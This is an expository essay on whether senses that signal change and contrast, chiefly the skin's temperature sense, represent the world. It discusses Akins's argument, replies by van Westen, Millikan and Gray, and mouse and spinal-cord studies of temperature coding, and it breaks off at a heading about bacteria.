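# Can senses that signal change and contrast be about the world?

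## The question, and Akins's argument from the senses

Many cells in an animal's sense organs respond more to changes and differences than to steady levels. The skin's temperature sense is the everyday example. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold water for a few minutes, then puts both into the same bowl of tepid water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. John Locke made the case famous in the seventeenth century, and philosophers still use it, as Parchment does in *Closing the Representational Gap* (2016).

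The bowl of water has one temperature, so what were the two feelings about? If they were about the temperature of the water, at least one was mistaken. If they were about the skin, both may have been right, because one hand was cooling and the other was warming. Or the nerve signals behind the feelings may not have been about anything, in which case neither feeling was right or wrong. In *Of Sensory Systems and the 'Aboutness' of Mental States* (1996), the philosopher Kathleen Akins based a general argument on cases like this. Akins concluded that the senses are a poor place to start explaining how minds come to be about the world. Philosophers have since disagreed about how much the argument shows.

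### The terms

Philosophers say a state has *aboutness*, or intentionality, when it is directed at, or represents, something other than itself. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) contrasts a sock, which is not about anything, with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which is about a tower and a city. The *content* of a state that represents something is what would have to be the case for the state to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* gives the example of remembering that one is out of coffee, where the content is that there is no coffee left. If there is in fact a packet at the back of the cupboard, the memory is inaccurate, which philosophers call *misrepresentation*.

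*Carrying information* is a weaker relation. One thing carries information about another when the two are correlated, so that the first makes the second more or less probable. Red spots on a child's face carry information about measles. If an allergy caused them, a doctor might make the wrong diagnosis, but the spots themselves would not be mistaken. Correlations are easy to find in a nervous system and are not mysterious. But a state with content can be in error, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in seeing how correlation alone could make that possible.

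The *proximal* stimulus is the one at the sense organ, and the *distal* stimulus is the one out in the world. For someone with a hand in a bowl of water, the heat in the skin is proximal and the water is distal. *Absolute coding* signals the level of a quantity, as a thermometer does. *Relative coding* signals a change or a difference, as "up 2%" gives the movement of a share without its price. *Contrast* is the difference between neighbouring or successive stimuli, usually as a proportion of the background level, so one extra candle makes a large contrast in a dim room and almost none in a sunlit one. *Adaptation* is the return of a sensory response towards its baseline while the stimulus stays the same. A lake that felt freezing stops feeling so after some minutes, although the water is no warmer. Adaptation also explains the bowl example, because each hand has adapted to its own bath,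 so the same tepid water is a step down in temperature for one and a step up for the other.

### Why theories of mind start from the senses

Akins's targets are naturalists about the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those cited in the 1996 paper include Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett, and Patricia and Paul Churchland. According to van Westen's doctoral thesis, *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception* (2023), which had Akins on its jury, naturalists want an account of aboutness that agrees with science, uses no further notions of meaning, and treats aboutness as a natural relation, such as causation or carrying information. An account that relied on further notions of meaning would be circular. Someone who explained why a thought is about coffee by citing a word in the brain that means "coffee" would still have to explain how that word got its meaning.

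Perception is an easier place than belief to start explaining how mental states can be about the world. In perception, the causal chain from the thing to the mental state is short, and the thing is usually there. People have beliefs about cities they have never visited and animals that never existed, where the chain is very long or missing. If aboutness comes from carrying information, a brain has to get that information through the senses, as the lecture slides of UC San Diego's *Representation II* point out. Karen Neander's *A mark of the mental* likewise takes sensory and perceptual representation to be the most tractable part of the old question of how thoughts get to be about anything. The hope is to explain perception first, and then to explain beliefs as built out of perceptual representations, or at least in the same way.

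That plan needs the senses to be a certain way, and Akins's complaint is that naturalists assumed they were that way without checking.

### The argument of 1996

Akins calls the assumption the *traditional view* of the senses. On this view, a sensory system must meet three requirements, which van Westen sets out with quotations from the 1996 paper.

Constant correlation requires that a signal be "produced when and only when a particular stimulus (or stimulus set) is present", so neither the signal nor the stimulus may occur without the other.

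Preserved structure requires relations among stimuli to reappear as relations among signals. For example, 30 °C lies between 20 °C and 40 °C, so the signal for 30 °C should lie between the signals for the other two.

The remaining demand is that the senses neither exaggerate nor omit. Akins expresses this with a metaphor, that the senses should be servile to the brain. Van Westen finds this demand somewhat vague, and takes it to mean that a sense should pass on a neutral picture containing all the available information and no more, and leave any processing that serves the animal's goals to later stages. A sense could fail this demand and still correlate perfectly with what it detects. For example, a gauge that doubled every reading in the upper half of its range would exaggerate, even though it would still give a different reading for every level.

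According to Akins, the skin's temperature sense fails all three. A given receptor can fire at the same rate at two different skin temperatures, and at different rates at the same temperature, depending on whether the skin is warming or cooling, so there is no constant correlation between firing rate and temperature. The signal also doesn't preserve the structure of temperatures, because two temperatures that produce the same firing rate have no distance between them in the signal, however far apart they are. Finally, the response varies with the body part. Parchment gives the example of someone stepping slowly into cold water, where the same fall in temperature is mild on the soles of the feet but a shock on the abdomen.

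Akins sees all this as evidence of what the skin's thermal system is for, not as proof that the skin is a bad thermometer. In a passage reproduced in UC San Diego's *What is Represented in the Brain?*, another set of lecture slides, Akins describes the system as a solution to a person's various thermal needs, including the need for a warning when heat or cold is doing damage or is about to. A rapid change in skin temperature is urgent even when the temperature is harmless, because it may lead to a harmful one. Akins calls such a sense *narcissistic*, meaning that what matters to the organism shapes the sense's signals, so they are not a neutral report of the stimulus.

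Akins therefore proposes that researchers ask what a sense is doing. According to Van Westen, Akins thinks the traditional view confuses what a sense represents with what its receptors respond to. The systems that control movement seldom need a complete and undistorted record, and an animal that had one would also need some way of reasoning from it to an action. The UC San Diego slides give the example of a bacterium, which needs to sense whether it is moving up or down a chemical gradient but does not need to measure the actual concentration.

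Some naturalists could fairly say they were already asking Akins's question. On Ruth Millikan's theory, for example, the primary function of a sensory state is to trigger and guide behaviour, and features of the world enter the account as the conditions under which that guidance succeeds. But this reply defends one kind of naturalism, and it gives up the neutral picture.

Akins also argues against treating any sense as a fixed detector, even a detector of something narcissistic. Muscles contain spindles, small organs that respond to stretch, and feedback alters how strongly they respond as the muscle lengthens or shortens. Akins infers that no single property goes with a given response. The UC San Diego slides answer that a detector can be sensitive to context and still be a detector, provided that whatever uses its output also responds to how the detector has been set. That seems right,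 and it means that an output that varies with the detector's setting is useful only to a system that can take the setting into account.

### Can the brain undo the distortion?

The most natural reply to Akins is that the brain might work out the temperature from the receptors' lopsided signals. This is called *decoding*, recovering a property of the world from sensory signals that do not by themselves settle it. Akins anticipated this reply and regarded it as little more than faith in the traditional view. In Akins's view, the evidence gives little reason to think that "all sensory systems" can decode the signals they produce.

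The word "all" in that sentence leaves open that some senses can decode their responses. It would be strange to deny this, because a single colour receptor in the eye responds to a range of wavelengths, and *General Principles of Sensory Systems*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, explains that the responses of a whole population of such receptors have to be combined for the full spectrum to be perceived. Akins's claim is that nobody may assume decoding, so anyone who says that a sense recovers a distal property has to show where the extra information comes from.

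Akins doubts that the brain can remove the ambiguity in the signals of warm and cold receptors by adding them up. The proportion of the two kinds varies from one patch of skin to the next, so the sum would lean warm in one place and cool in another unless the brain could weight the signals by the local proportion, and Akins thinks it unlikely that the brain has that information. Van Westen replies that people and other mammals seldom confuse warm with cool, so a reliable correlation must exist somewhere in the nervous system even if nobody yet knows the whole mechanism. This reply establishes that the brain can tell warming from cooling, or warm from cool, but not that it recovers the temperature of the water, and the two hands in the bowl are evidence that it often does not.

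Romain Brette, a neuroscientist in Paris, has a related worry that neural codes in general carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. An experimenter who has set the temperature of a probe can read a firing rate as a sign of that temperature, but the animal has no independent access to the probe. On Brette's view, perceptual systems have to build their information from the relations between sensory signals and actions, which is harder than looking up an answer in a table.

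Van Westen also objects that the demand for constant correlation is far too strong, which is a more serious problem for the argument as Akins states it. Probably no signal in any nervous system occurs when and only when one stimulus is present, and a theory based on information requires much less. Suppose the skin could be at any of eight equally likely temperatures, and a certain firing rate occurs at exactly two of them. The rate fails the "when and only when" condition because it leaves open which of the two is present. But it narrows the possibilities from eight to two, which provides two of the three bits needed to identify the temperature. A brain that got the last bit from another source could then identify it.

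So the failure of constant correlation refutes the view that we can determine what a receptor represents from its response alone, but it does not show that the senses carry too little information to represent anything.

Even a successful decoder would not answer all of Akins's argument. People think about objects that last through time, have stable properties and belong to kinds. Parchment quotes Akins's description of this as the "ability to impose stability, order, and uniformity upon a conception of the world". Akins calls it the ontological project and contrasts it with the sensory-motor project of getting a body through its tasks. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can wonder whether the fly on the window is the same fly as before, but a frog eats equally well either way, and nothing in its visual system needs to register the difference. If the senses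 were made for the sensory-motor project, a theory of how they work might never develop into a theory of thought.

The UC San Diego slides reply that vision does represent tables and chairs, after a great deal of processing. For temperature, the slides of *What is Represented in the Brain?* suggest that the concept came about differently. People noticed that water freezes and boils at definite points, made instruments and scales, and then worked out what the instruments were measuring. If that is how the concept arose, a belief that it is 30 °C outside depends a good deal on thermometers, and the skin did not have to supply the concept, which Akins could readily accept.

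### Three conclusions that are easily run together

What follows about the sensory states themselves? At least three answers are on offer, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

One view is that sensory states that signal change and contrast represent nothing, and so cannot be inaccurate. They are links in a chain of control, although it may be useful to know what triggers them. On this view, thoughts are about things, but the senses are not, or not usually. Van Westen reads Akins this way.

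A different answer is that these senses represent only how conditions affect the organism. The cool feeling in the hand would mean something like "this skin is losing heat fast enough to matter". Researchers with no interest in Akins's argument have held similar views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on touch, citing the physiologist A. D. Craig, describes a view that sensations of temperature, itches and tingles are mainly about the body's present state and help keep it stable.

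Or the senses may represent objective properties in relation to the organism. Van Westen cites Mohan Matthen and Bence Nanay, who work along these lines. Matthen treats a sensory system as a sorting machine that assigns distal things to classes the system partly imposes. Nanay argues that a person about to pick something up needs to represent its weight in relation to their own strength, not in kilograms. "This box is too heavy for me" depends on the lifter, but it is still about the box, because it becomes false if someone empties the box.

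The last two answers are the hardest to tell apart, since both mention the organism, but an example shows how they differ. Suppose a hand lies in water at a steady temperature, its blood supply drops, and the skin cools, producing a signal of cooling. If the signal is about the state of the skin, it is accurate. If it is about the water, in terms of what that hand is used to, it is inaccurate, because the water has not changed. If the signal represents nothing, it is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

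According to the UC San Diego slides, Akins's 1996 paper suggests two different positions on whether the senses represent anything. In one passage Akins says that even simple actions draw on specialised information which "requires diverse representational schemes", so the objection there seems to be to the traditional account of *what* the senses represent. Elsewhere in the paper Akins writes of "nonrepresentational systems". Readers have disagreed as a result. In a summary for the Diversity Reading List, Nick Novelli takes Akins to hold that the senses represent information according to the interests of the organism, whereas van Westen takes Akins to reject that answer.

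The wavering matters because the argument supports the two positions unequally. The evidence from the skin shows that a sense can be selective, biased and geared to the animal's needs. To conclude that such a sense represents nothing, one must also assume that only a neutral picture can represent, and that assumption belongs to the traditional view. A walker's map drawn in minutes instead of kilometres is distorted by the walker's interests, but it is still a map of the hills. Van Westen similarly argues that Akins equates representation with the traditional view of it and so rejects both. On van Westen's own theory, a state's content is only the part of the information it carries that explains how the system performs its task, so the definition already takes into account what the sense is doing. Van Westen therefore regards the dispute as partly about the word "representation".

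This is only partly so, however. Van Westen also concedes that contents fixed by an animal's tasks do not give us the easy route from the senses to knowledge of an objective world that the traditional view seemed to provide. That route was a large part of what the naturalists wanted.

### Four tests

Four tests help decide which conclusion fits a given sense, since general argument will not settle it. A sense may pass some tests and fail others.

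A state passes the test of information if it carries information about a property of the world. The example of the eight temperatures shows that this test is easy to pass. Almost any receptor passes it for several properties at once, both proximal and distal, so passing it is not enough to determine what a state is about.

The next test is whether the organism uses the information. Tree rings carry information about the tree's age, but nothing in the tree responds to them as a sign of its age. A sensory state passes if some system in the organism acts on it and the action succeeds because the state correlates with the property in question.

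The test of error is whether the state can be wrong, as opposed to merely unusual or badly timed. To be wrong, it must fall short of some standard. Many naturalists take that standard from biological function, meaning what the state or its user was selected to do, an approach called *teleosemantics*. The UC San Diego slides use a car's speedometer as a model. It can stop measuring speed while the needle still points at a number, which the driver continues to treat as the speed. Calling that an error requires some reason to say that the needle is supposed to give the speed.

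The last test is *constancy*, which is whether the state holds steady when only the proximal stimulus varies. By candlelight, the pages of a book send yellowish light to the eye, but the reader still sees white paper. Norman, Akins, Heywood and Kentridge (2014), whose abstract is in Simon Fraser University's *Recent Articles & Abstracts*, looked for constancy without conscious seeing. They showed people a coloured surface, followed by a second surface that masked the first from awareness. The two were under different illumination, so the hidden surface could match the visible one either in surface colour or in the light it reflected. The hidden surface affected responses to the visible one when the surface colours matched, but not when the reflected light did. Some stage of vision was therefore tracking the surface through a change in the light, before or without any experience of it. The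 bowl of tepid water gives the opposite result, because the distal property is the same for both hands but the responses differ.

Theorists disagree over which of these tests a state has to pass. Van Westen requires information that explains how a system performs its task, and so counts the skin's signals as representations of temperature despite their biases. Tyler Burge requires more. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), Burge holds in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that perception by its nature represents objective particulars, meaning individual things that exist whether or not anyone perceives them. He treats constancy as the mark of such representation, so a signal could be informative, useful and even liable to malfunction, and still be only a sensory response. Frances Egan, whose position the UC San Diego slides discuss, doubts that brain states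 have any content of their own, and regards talk of content as a gloss that theorists add to pick those states out. The same slides describe theorists who would drop the question, because they think equations relating body, brain and surroundings can explain behaviour without mentioning representations.

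## The skin's temperature sense

Temperature was Akins's main example in 1996. It suits the four tests well because an experimenter can set the temperature of a patch of skin to within a fraction of a degree and record how the nerves respond. Physiologists can now also record from hundreds of brain cells at once in a mouse while its paw warms or cools, which gives us experimental evidence on some questions that Akins had to argue from the receptors alone.

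### Warm and cold receptors

People have separate nerve fibres for mild warmth and mild cold, and others for painful heat and painful cold. Cold fibres conduct signals at 5 to 30 metres per second and warm fibres at 0.5 to 2, according to *Material recognition based on thermal cues* (Ho, 2017), a review of how people tell metal from wood by touch.

If the skin stays at one temperature, each fibre settles to a steady firing rate, and a graph of that rate against temperature is bell-shaped. Cold receptors fire fastest somewhere between 20 and 30 °C and, on van Westen's figures, nearly stop below 17 °C and above 40 °C. Warm receptors begin firing at about 30 °C, peak in the low forties and nearly stop above 50 °C. Because each curve rises and then falls, most firing rates occur at two temperatures. A cold receptor fires equally fast at 21 °C and 29 °C, for example, so its rate alone doesn't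 indicate which temperature the skin is at.

When the skin cools, cold receptors fire in a burst, well above the steady rate for the new temperature, and then fall back within seconds. When the skin warms, they stop firing for a while before they recover. Warm receptors fire in a burst when the skin warms and pause when it cools.

The density of the receptors also varies across the body, as does the ratio of cold to warm ones, though cold receptors are more numerous everywhere. Sensitivity varies too. Ho reports that, with the skin at 33 °C, the pad at the base of the thumb can detect a cooling of 0.11 °C and a warming of 0.20 °C, while the thresholds for the index finger are 0.30 °C and 0.55 °C. The face is more sensitive than either, especially the lips.

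Those thresholds are for sudden changes. If skin temperature changes by less than a tenth of a degree per second and stays between 30 and 36 °C, a person may not notice a change of 4 or 5 °C. The sense can therefore detect a sudden fall of about a tenth of a degree but miss a slow one about forty times as large, so it would work poorly as a thermometer but reasonably well as an alarm.

### The three bowls, step by step

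Van Westen describes a version of the bowl experiment with hot water at 40 °C, cold water at 10 °C and tepid water at 27 °C.

The hand from the hot bowl is easier to explain. Its skin starts near 40 °C, where the cold receptors barely fire and the warm receptors fire at close to their peak rate. The skin cools by up to 13 °C in the tepid water. The cold receptors fire in a burst and the warm receptors stop firing, so the water feels cool. After the burst, the cold receptors keep firing fast, because 27 °C is in the range where their steady rate is highest.

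Van Westen argues that the hand from the cold bowl feels warm because its skin warms by a large amount, so the warm receptors respond with a large burst. This is probably part of the answer, but 27 °C is below the temperature at which warm receptors start to fire steadily and close to the temperature at which cold receptors fire fastest. If only steady rates mattered, the tepid water should feel cool to both hands. The warmth in the hand from the cold bowl must therefore come from the change itself, through either a brief burst in the warm receptors or a brief silence in the cold ones.

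The illusion also has limits. Van Westen describes experiments, published by Tritsch in 1990, in which it occurred only within a certain range of tepid temperatures. The range was narrower when people gripped solid probes instead of putting their hands in water, and the effect was weaker still when they touched the probes with their fingertips. In another of Tritsch's experiments, described by Ho, people adapted their two hands to different temperatures, then felt a test object with one hand and tried to find a matching temperature with the other. They matched accurately when the object was much hotter or colder than the skin, but made errors when it was close to skin temperature.

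The effect can reverse. In 1970 Egeth had people rest one hand on a warmer plate and the other on a cooler one (at 35 °C and 32 °C, for example), and then moved both hands to plates at 40 °C. The new plate should feel warmer to the hand from the cooler plate, and it often did. But for some pairs of temperatures and some adaptation times, it felt warmer to the hand from the warmer plate, which would not happen if the sense signalled only the latest change.

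### Levels and changes in the mouse brain

In *The cellular coding of temperature in the mammalian cortex* (2023), Vestergaard, Carta and colleagues looked for temperature signals in the brains of awake mice. They used calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active. Each mouse rested a front paw on a small plate that could heat or cool quickly, while a microscope recorded the glow through a glass window in the skull. The plate usually started at 32 °C, about normal skin temperature, and changed to a new temperature for two seconds.

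The primary somatosensory cortex, an area better known for touch, responded to cooling but hardly at all to warming. The posterior insular cortex, further down the side of the brain, responded strongly to both. The team recorded 746 temperature-sensitive neurons there in seven mice. Of these, 470 responded when the plate cooled by ten degrees and 401 when it warmed by ten degrees, including 125 that responded to both.

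To separate relative from absolute coding, the researchers then let the paw adapt to 26 °C or 22 °C instead of 32 °C and presented warming and cooling again. A cell that signals change should respond to a given rise or fall in the same way whatever the starting temperature, while the response of a cell that signals the level should depend on the final temperature.

The response to cooling depended on the size of the fall and hardly at all on the starting temperature, whereas the response to warming depended on the temperature the plate reached. When the paw had adapted to 26 °C or 22 °C, the warm response often appeared only once the plate reached 34 °C. A rise of six degrees from 32 °C ends at 38 °C, well within the range that produces a warm response, but the same rise from 22 °C ends at 28 °C and would usually produce little or no response.

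These results describe the population as a whole, but individual cool neurons varied. Some responded briefly and others for as long as the paw stayed cool. The brief responders fired when the temperature fell at about 130 °C per second but not at about 1 °C per second, while the sustained ones responded about equally to both. Warm responses were mostly sustained and started later, about 320 milliseconds after the stimulus began, compared with 80 milliseconds for cool. Vestergaard and colleagues point out that neurons in the fruit fly have very similar features. Some respond briefly as the temperature drops, and others stay active while it remains cold.

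About 5% of the warm-responsive neurons, which would be about twenty cells, responded to warming and also to slight cooling, but not to strong cooling. Their activity therefore rose with the skin's temperature, whether the plate had warmed or cooled. The researchers call them thermometer neurons and know of no nerves in the skin itself that respond this way.

The team also tested whether mice use the posterior insula to detect temperature changes. They trained thirsty mice to lick a spout for water when the plate changed temperature. On some trials they shone light into the posterior insula to switch on inhibitory neurons, which silenced the cells around them. Mice trained on warming then missed more of the changes at every size tested, from 4 to 10 °C. Mice trained on cooling missed more of the falls of 0.5, 1 and 2 °C but still detected a fall of 10 °C, even when the researchers silenced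 the somatosensory cortex as well, so some other route must be enough to detect a large, sudden cooling. Mice with the insula silenced still licked for free water and responded to a sound, so they had not missed the temperature changes simply because they were less willing to lick.

### The spinal cord and the receptors

Temperature signals from the skin encode heat as a level and cold as a change before they reach the cortex. In *The coding of cutaneous temperature in the spinal cord*, Ran, Hoon and Chen (2016) imaged spinal neurons in mice while heating or cooling the skin. The response of heat-sensitive neurons depended on the temperature reached, while the response of cold-sensitive neurons depended on the size of the drop.

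In *Encoding of cutaneous stimuli by lamina I projection neurons*, Chisholm, Lo Re and colleagues (2021) got a partly different answer from cells that carry signals from the spinal cord towards the brain. These projection neurons make up only about 5% of the cells in their layer, lamina I. When the researchers cooled a hind paw by ten degrees from six different starting points between 42 and 17 °C, the response grew as the final temperature got lower. In another experiment, they cooled the paw to 10 °C from different starting points, a drop of between 7 and 32 degrees, and the response was about the same each time.

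On these measures, the spinal cord's cold-sensing output neurons follow the temperature level, which is the opposite of what Ran and colleagues found. But their response faded within seconds if the paw stayed cold. The cells therefore signal a temperature when the paw reaches it and then stop, so neither "relative" nor "absolute" quite describes them.

Most of the heat-responsive cells started to respond only at around 44 °C, which is painfully hot. But if the paw had first adapted to a temperature below 32 °C, they did not respond at all, even when the plate reached 50 °C. In this pathway, the *heat* signal depended on the temperature the paw had adapted to.

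Chisholm and colleagues think the two studies differ because Ran and colleagues recorded from spinal neurons of every kind, most of which pass signals on only within the spinal cord. It may also matter that the projection neurons run to the parabrachial area, a part of the brainstem that helps to control body temperature, because keeping the body near 37 °C requires information about temperature levels as well as changes. Van Westen describes work by Yahiro and colleagues from 2017 on rats with damage to the thalamus, the relay through which temperature signals reach the cortex. Those rats still moved to comfortable floor plates and avoided ones that were too hot or too cold. So at least two parts of the brain use the skin's signals, and they seem to receive different ones.

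Recent work has started to trace this division of labour to molecules in the nerve endings. Abd El Hay, Kamm and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging roles of TRPV1 and TRPM2 in warm-temperature detection*, studied two ion channels, proteins that let charged particles into a cell when it warms. The researchers grew mouse sensory neurons in dishes and warmed them in steps, each with a quick rise followed by a steady phase. In normal cultures, roughly 6% of the neurons responded to mild warmth, and most of these started during the rise. Neurons from mice without TRPV1 responded less often, and those that did mostly started in the steady phase. Extra TRPV1 had the opposite effect, so this channel seems to matter for how quickly neurons respond.

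Mice without TRPM2 behaved as if they lacked a signal of the temperature level. Given a chamber at 31 °C and another at 34 or 38 °C, normal mice came to prefer 31 °C and mice without TRPM2 did not. Mice without TRPV1 chose 31 °C about as often as normal mice, although they crossed between the chambers more. But Abd El Hay and colleagues found no change in the steady phase of the response in neurons without TRPM2, as would be expected if the channel supplied that signal. They suggest that it may act in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls body temperature and is itself sensitive to heat.

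Ghitani, von Buchholtz and colleagues (2025) examined which cells carry the magnitude in *A distributed coding logic for thermosensation and inflammatory pain*. They sorted 1,588 neurons that serve the cheeks of mice by the genes they express. Heat activated several classes of cell, and the mix of classes changed as the temperature rose. One class that textbooks treat as a detector of painful heat responded in a graded way from 37 °C to 50 °C. The researchers compare these classes to the cones of the eye, where no single type identifies a colour and the brain has to compare several. Cooling may have a more dedicated pathway. Davenport reports in *How Cool Touch Travels From Skin to Brain* that Bo Duan and colleagues have traced a spinal circuit in mice that carries cool signals from the skin to the brain.

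### Temperature as a condition for success

Akins claims that such signals may not be about anything. One reply applies Millikan's theory to temperature. On this view, the outside temperature is a condition that has to hold for the behaviour to do any good, rather than something the sense has the job of reporting. When a burst from the cold receptors makes an animal pull its paw off the ice, pulling away helps because the ice is cold. This kind of strategy could only have evolved if the way the signals steered behaviour depended reliably enough on conditions outside the animal.

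Unlike correlation alone, the reply provides a way to test whether a signal is in error. Menthol opens TRPM8, the main ion channel in cold receptors, and makes skin feel cool without cooling it. If the cool signal makes an animal shiver or look for shelter, the behaviour is wasted, because the cold that normally makes it worthwhile is absent. That gives us a reason to call the signal false and not merely unusual.

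It is less clear that the condition has to be the temperature outside the skin. Pulling a paw off the ice protects the skin because the skin is losing heat at a rate that may soon harm it. A mild but wet wind can draw heat away as quickly, and a well-insulated object as cold as the ice may not. So the condition that explains why the behaviour succeeds could be the state of the skin, and the outside temperature could be only the usual cause of that state. The reply therefore identifies something the signal can misrepresent, but it doesn't settle whether that is in the skin or outside it.

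### Van Westen's temperature theory

Van Westen defends the more ambitious view that the sense represents temperatures. It can represent the temperature of the body's core, a patch of skin or an object, and touch helps determine which. When pressure and coolness come from the same place on the hand, the brain assigns the coolness to the object the hand is touching. Van Westen compares this to flavour, which people locate in the mouth although much of it comes from receptors in the nose.

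Any such theory has to deal with the receptors' bell-shaped response curves, because the warm receptors can fire at the same rate at 35 °C and 48 °C. Van Westen's main suggestion is that the brain compares types of receptor. The cold receptors are active at 35 °C and silent at 48 °C, so the two rates together can distinguish these temperatures. Akins objects that the proportions of the two types vary. Van Westen answers that the brain may not have to weigh them, because it could rely on whether a warm signal is present.

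A 2020 study by Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues, described by van Westen, found that mice can detect a 1 °C warming of the paw, and that this depends on both fibres that warming activates and fibres that it silences. Mice without the cold channel TRPM8, which does not respond to warmth, lacked the fibres that warming silences and could not perceive warmth. A report by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) describes similar recordings from mouse forepaw skin, in which some fibres fired faster as the temperature rose from 32 °C towards 48 °C. If one set of fibres fires faster while another stops firing, the skin is warming, however many warm receptors the patch has.

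That is a good answer to Akins's worry about proportions. But it gives the brain only the direction of a temperature change, not its size, and some of the original ambiguity remains. The warm receptors are nearly silent at both 21 °C and 29 °C, so the brain cannot use their silence to tell the two temperatures apart. It would need some further difference, such as the size of the burst of firing on the way to each temperature.

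Van Westen also points out that people can touch two objects and say which is warmer. Some part of the nervous system must therefore preserve the order of temperatures, even if no single receptor does. This counts against Akins's claim that the sense fails to preserve structure, although it doesn't show where the order is preserved.

### Overshoot as a forecast

Van Westen treats the burst on cooling, which looks like exaggeration, as an early warning. On this view, the burst signals the anticipated temperature, and later firing signals the actual one. The early warning is useful because the body would respond too late if it waited until its skin was dangerously cold.

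A small calculation shows what this idea implies for the bowls. Suppose a receptor's output depends on a forecast made by extending the present trend:

$$T_{\text{forecast}} = T + \tau \, \frac{dT}{dt}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature of the skin and $\tau$ is how far ahead the forecast is made. Skin touching something cooler cools quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along an exponential curve, and it warms in the same way. Suppose for simplicity that the curve has a time constant of 10 seconds. In water at 27 °C, the hand from the 40 °C bowl then starts to cool at 1.3 °C per second, and the hand from the 10 °C bowl starts to warm at 1.7 °C per second. If the forecast is for 10 seconds ahead, it is exactly 27 °C for both hands and there is no illusion. If it is for 20 seconds ahead, it is 14 °C for the hand from the 40 °C bowl and 44 °C for the hand from the 10 °C bowl.

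On van Westen's reading, the two hands disagree because the forecast extends too far ahead for the situation, and both are wrong. This makes the illusion an ordinary misrepresentation. Its content is that the skin is heading for 14 °C, which is false because the skin is heading for 27 °C. The mistake may also do little harm, if a false alarm has only minor consequences.

The mouse data provide little evidence of such a forecast in the brain, though. A forecast has to start from the present temperature, so a five-degree fall from 22 °C should produce a colder forecast than a five-degree fall from 32 °C. In the cortex, falls of the same size produced about the same cool response whatever the starting temperature. Those cells could warn that the skin is cooling, but they don't indicate what temperature it will reach. The spinal projection neurons did follow the temperature level, but they responded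 no more strongly to cooling at 2 °C per second than at 0.2 °C per second, so they aren't using the rate of cooling to predict a temperature. The receptors in the skin do combine level and rate, and a forecast may exist in other cells. For now, there is better evidence for an early warning of cooling than for a forecast of the temperature to come.

### Temperature or heat flow?

Van Westen discusses at length a rival proposal from the philosopher Richard Gray, who thinks that experiences of hot and cold represent the exchange of heat between the body and its surroundings. Temperature is a single scale that runs upwards, but experience has two sides, hot and cold, with a neutral zone between them. Heat flow has the same structure, since heat can flow into the body, out of it or not at all.

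Gray's proposal does well on the bowls. Heat flows out of the hand that feels cool and into the hand that feels warm, so both hands are right. It also does well on everyday materials. Metal at room temperature feels colder than wood at room temperature, and Ho explains why. When skin touches an object, the surface where they meet moves quickly towards a contact temperature, which to a first approximation is

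$$T_c = \frac{e_o T_o + e_s T_s}{e_o + e_s}$$

where $T_o$ and $T_s$ are the starting temperatures of the object and the skin, and $e_o$ and $e_s$ are their contact coefficients, a measure of how readily each material conducts and stores heat. Ho gives the coefficient as 1,170 for skin, 24,000 for aluminium, 1,500 for glass and 220 for foam, all in the same units. Take skin at 32 °C and objects at 20 °C. The contact temperature is then about 20.6 °C for aluminium, 25.3 °C for glass and 30.1 °C for foam. The objects are equally cold, but they draw heat out of the hand at very different speeds.

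If the feeling is about the object's temperature, it is always wrong about at least some of these materials, whereas it can be right about all of them if it is about heat flow or the skin. The supposed error is also useful, because people can use coldness alone to tell apart materials whose contact coefficients differ by a factor of about three. Ho remarks that this would be impossible if we sensed only the materials' physical temperature.

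Van Westen concedes that the evidence from materials favours Gray, as does the fact that a larger warm patch feels hotter and not just larger. But van Westen objects that the bell curves are as much of a problem for heat flow as for temperature, because if two temperatures produce the same firing rate, so do the two rates of heat flow that go with them. Van Westen also argues that adaptation fits poorly with heat flow. Experimenters often use probes with water running through them, so the skin cannot warm the probe, yet the burst of firing still dies away within seconds.

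Van Westen's best objection concerns the neutral point. A body at 37 °C stops exchanging heat with its surroundings when they are also at about 37 °C, and most people find a room at that temperature uncomfortably hot. In a room that feels neither hot nor cold, the body is constantly losing heat, as it must to get rid of the heat it produces. If losing heat felt cold, we would nearly always feel cold. Van Westen's own explanation for the two-sided experience is that being too hot and being too cold call for different responses, so it makes sense for them to feel different and for the safe range to feel like nothing much. Gray could reply that the proposal is mainly about touching objects rather than rooms, but the same receptors serve both.

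The mouse experiments raise another problem for Gray's proposal. When a paw has adapted to 22 °C and the plate warms to 30 °C, heat flows into the paw, but the cortex usually gives little or no warm response. A signal of incoming heat should not require a temperature of 34 °C. Cool responses fit the proposal better, since a larger drop in temperature draws more heat out of the paw. Perhaps neither proposal is right about both warm and cool signals, and warm signals are closer to being about temperature than cool ones are.

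### Detecting a change and knowing a temperature

Akins asked for evidence of decoding, and the warm response in the cortex doesn't really provide it. Warm fibres in the skin already depend on absolute temperature, so the cortical response may depend on it only because its input does. The thermometer neurons are better evidence, because their pattern doesn't seem to exist in the skin's nerves, so the brain must have built it by combining signals. They show that decoding occurs on at least a small scale.

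They don't show that the mouse uses the result. In the licking task every trial started at 32 °C, so a rise of six degrees always ended at 38 °C. A mouse could do the task perfectly by noticing that the paw was getting warmer, without knowing how warm it was. A better test would reward licking only at 30 °C, with the paw starting at 22 °C on some trials and 38 °C on others. A mouse with only a change signal would fail, because it would have to respond sometimes to warming and sometimes to cooling. Silencing the thermometer neurons alone during such a task would also be worthwhile, if anyone can find a way.

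The chamber experiments come closer to showing that the skin signals steady temperature as well as change. A mouse that settles at 31 °C and leaves 34 °C is responding to a temperature difference that lasts for minutes, long after any burst of activity from the skin has faded. But the air in a chamber affects the whole animal, and the brain has its own temperature sensors, so the mouse may not be relying on its skin alone.

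These recordings also can't be used to distinguish a response to the skin's temperature from a response to the object's. The plate was always the same material, and the skin's temperature soon followed the plate's, so a cell that responded to either would have responded to both. Constancy would require a cell, or a mouse, to respond in the same way to aluminium and foam at 20 °C, although the aluminium brings the skin to about 21 °C and the foam leaves it at about 30 °C. Humans don't show this constancy, since a tiled floor feels colder than a bath mat at the same temperature.

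## A bacterium that follows a chemical gradient

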